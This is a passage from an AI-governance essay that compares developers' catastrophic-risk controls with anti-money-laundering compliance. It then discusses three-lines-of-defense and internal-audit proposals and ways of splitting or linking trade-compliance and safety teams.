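Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that anti-money-laundering rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the sums behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol also complained that 30 years of rules had produced no measure of whether they reduced or prevented crime.

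Any such percentage is partly guesswork, because nobody knows how much criminals earn. The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering* quotes Pol's own warning that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings "cannot be definitive". Judge and Kashyap cite higher estimates of 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, but even these would hardly count as success.

Judge and Kashyap make a better objection. They argue that seizures are the wrong measure, because a system that deterred every launderer would seize nothing and a weak one could seize large sums if crime were common enough. They look instead at how investigators use the banks' reports. The Government Accountability Office surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies, and 72% had used the reports in existing investigations. The US tax agency's criminal investigators said that in more than 83% of the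 cases they recommended for prosecution over three years, there was a bank report related to the main subject.

These figures show that the reports are useful to investigators, but not how much crime the reports prevent, because an investigator may open a file that changes nothing. Judge and Kashyap seem right to conclude that law enforcement would cost more and be less effective without the system, but that the system falls far short of what it could do.

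US financial institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but banks may also be reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves. Regulators would probably get the same defensive reporting from AI developers if they punished them for each missed report and never for a useless one. Developers could avoid Pol's complaint by deciding at the start what to measure, such as how many planted test requests their controls catch and how long staff take to respond.

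Banking also offers some support for anchoring, because governments have repeatedly given its compliance system new targets. Congress built the system to help enforce criminal and tax law, then extended it to the drug trade and, after September 2001, to terrorist financing. When Russia invaded Ukraine, banks used the same staff and software to enforce sanctions. The Treasury's financial crimes unit examined 7,000 reports in 2022 and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials and sanctioned people. Most of the 454 cited guidance that the unit had already published. An existing compliance network can therefore take up a new threat quickly once somebody has described what to look for, but such a description is often missing for catastrophic risk from AI.

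As the United States tightened its supervision of banks, money laundering also shifted toward money-transfer businesses, where supervision is far less effective, according to Judge and Kashyap. If one AI developer turns users away, they can likewise go to another developer or download a model.

The comparison with money laundering is limited because developers can tolerate far less failure. A country can still function if it misses 99% of its laundered money, but a developer that stops 99 out of 100 attempts to build a mass-casualty weapon may still have contributed to a disaster. Such attempts are also far rarer than laundering, so stopping each one is worth much more and can justify many more false alarms. A developer also has the advantage of seeing the request before the crime, whereas a bank usually sees the money afterward.

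### Schuett's proposals for the three lines and internal audit

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes applying the three lines to AI risk, with research leads and product managers in the first line and risk, legal and compliance staff in the second. The aim is to close gaps, such as when two teams each assume the other is handling a danger.

Schuett places a legal and compliance team in the second line if it only advises, and in the first if it is responsible for making sure the company complies. This creates a problem for the anchoring idea, because a trade compliance team with the power to block model releases would be operating one of the company's most important controls, and someone else would have to judge whether it was blocking the right ones.

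Schuett leans toward combining teams rather than splitting them. He advises large technology companies to expand their existing risk team's job to cover AI, because a separate AI team could blur responsibility. He also advises against giving second-line duties to safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as risk managers. But he has in mind a team with a broad view of the company's risks, while trade compliance specialists have spent their careers on one body of law.

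The evidence behind the model is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% reported that their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 audit heads at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the survey measured perceptions in a small sample, and none of this evidence concerns AI. Critics of the model add that people may become less careful when several teams are responsible, because each team relies on the others.

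Schuett's later paper, on internal audit, is more concrete about AI. Auditors could examine how a developer chooses which dangerous abilities to test for. They could use one set of test results to predict the next, to learn how far to trust such tests. They could sit in meetings to see whether staff take the safety framework seriously or treat it as a formality, and receive complaints from employees who fear retaliation. Schuett accepts that audits would slow some releases, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

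*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what auditors examine into models, the systems around them, and governance. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost a lot and go out of date as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of systems cover access controls, logs and incident response, and use many of the skills that security auditors already have. Audits of governance cover who may approve or stop a release. Trade compliance staff have relevant experience with systems and governance, but almost none with models.

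Another problem is that annual audits suit governance, which changes slowly, much better than they suit models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, so a model that auditors examined in January might have three successors by the end of the year. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already decide who will assure the board that their management of systemic risk is adequate. An internal audit team is an obvious candidate, though the code leaves the choice to developers.

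An internal team has limited independence from the company that pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes outside auditors with access to non-public information, who would examine a company's internal use of models, its security and its safety decisions, as well as its released products. Regulators already provide some of this outside pressure for trade compliance.

### Three ways to arrange the work

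A developer could merge trade compliance and catastrophic-risk management into one function. Its head could see a customer's whole record, stop a sale or a launch, and answer to the board for both areas. In the ransomware case, nobody would spend a day deciding which team should investigate. This would suit a small developer with few specialists.

If one person headed both trade compliance and catastrophic-risk management, catastrophic risk could get too little attention. Trade work brings deadlines, fines and calls from regulators, while catastrophic risk may produce no incident for years and then a terrible one. With a license application due on Friday, the head would be tempted to put off an awkward question about a model's test results. The head would also tend to hire people with similar training, and a department of trade lawyers might assume a model is safe because its safety file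 is complete. And because the same official would need the Commerce Department's goodwill for licenses, the company could find it harder to disagree with the government about safety.

Full separation avoids most of this. Safety staff could judge models by their own standards, hire biologists and security researchers, and tell the board that a lawful launch was too dangerous. Trade staff could concentrate on work where violations already carry heavy penalties. But if each team found a customer only slightly worrying, neither might act. The misuse team might close the hacker's account without asking who paid for it, and the sanctions lead might never learn that the account existed. On catastrophic risk, Anthropic's published policies and postings are closer to separation than to a merger, although its misuse team does send cases to the sanctions lead.

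The best choice for a large developer is probably to keep the functions separate but require them to share certain information and cases. Each would keep its own experts and its own head. The agreement between them could be quite short:

- The misuse team sends trade compliance any closed account with signs of a false identity, a hidden owner or a foreign government behind it.
- Trade compliance tells the safety staff when a screened customer seeks unusual amounts of computing, fewer safeguards or access to weights.
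- Either head can pause a sale, and the safety head can also pause a launch.
- Internal auditors test both functions and the handovers between them.

This arrangement would have caught the hacker's other accounts and brought in people who could verify the Ohio user's story. It would have detected the agent only if the developer had also extended its monitoring to internal use, so the developer would need to assign that job explicitly to the safety staff. They could use trade compliance's methods for permissions and logs.

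Sharing the trade team's records with safety staff can cause problems. Safety staff don't need to see every customer's passport, and a foreign researcher on the safety team may need a license to read some of the trade team's technical files. Lawyers will want to keep parts of an investigation confidential. The developer could limit most of these problems by sharing case files when a rule calls for it instead of giving everyone access to one large database.

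The two heads will sometimes disagree, for example over a customer who is worrying but legal to serve, or a safety partner abroad who is valuable but hard to license. If the law forbids a transaction, the trade lawyers' decision has to stand. Otherwise, the transaction should stay paused until a senior executive outside sales decides in writing. The auditors should tell the board how often that executive has overruled the safety head.
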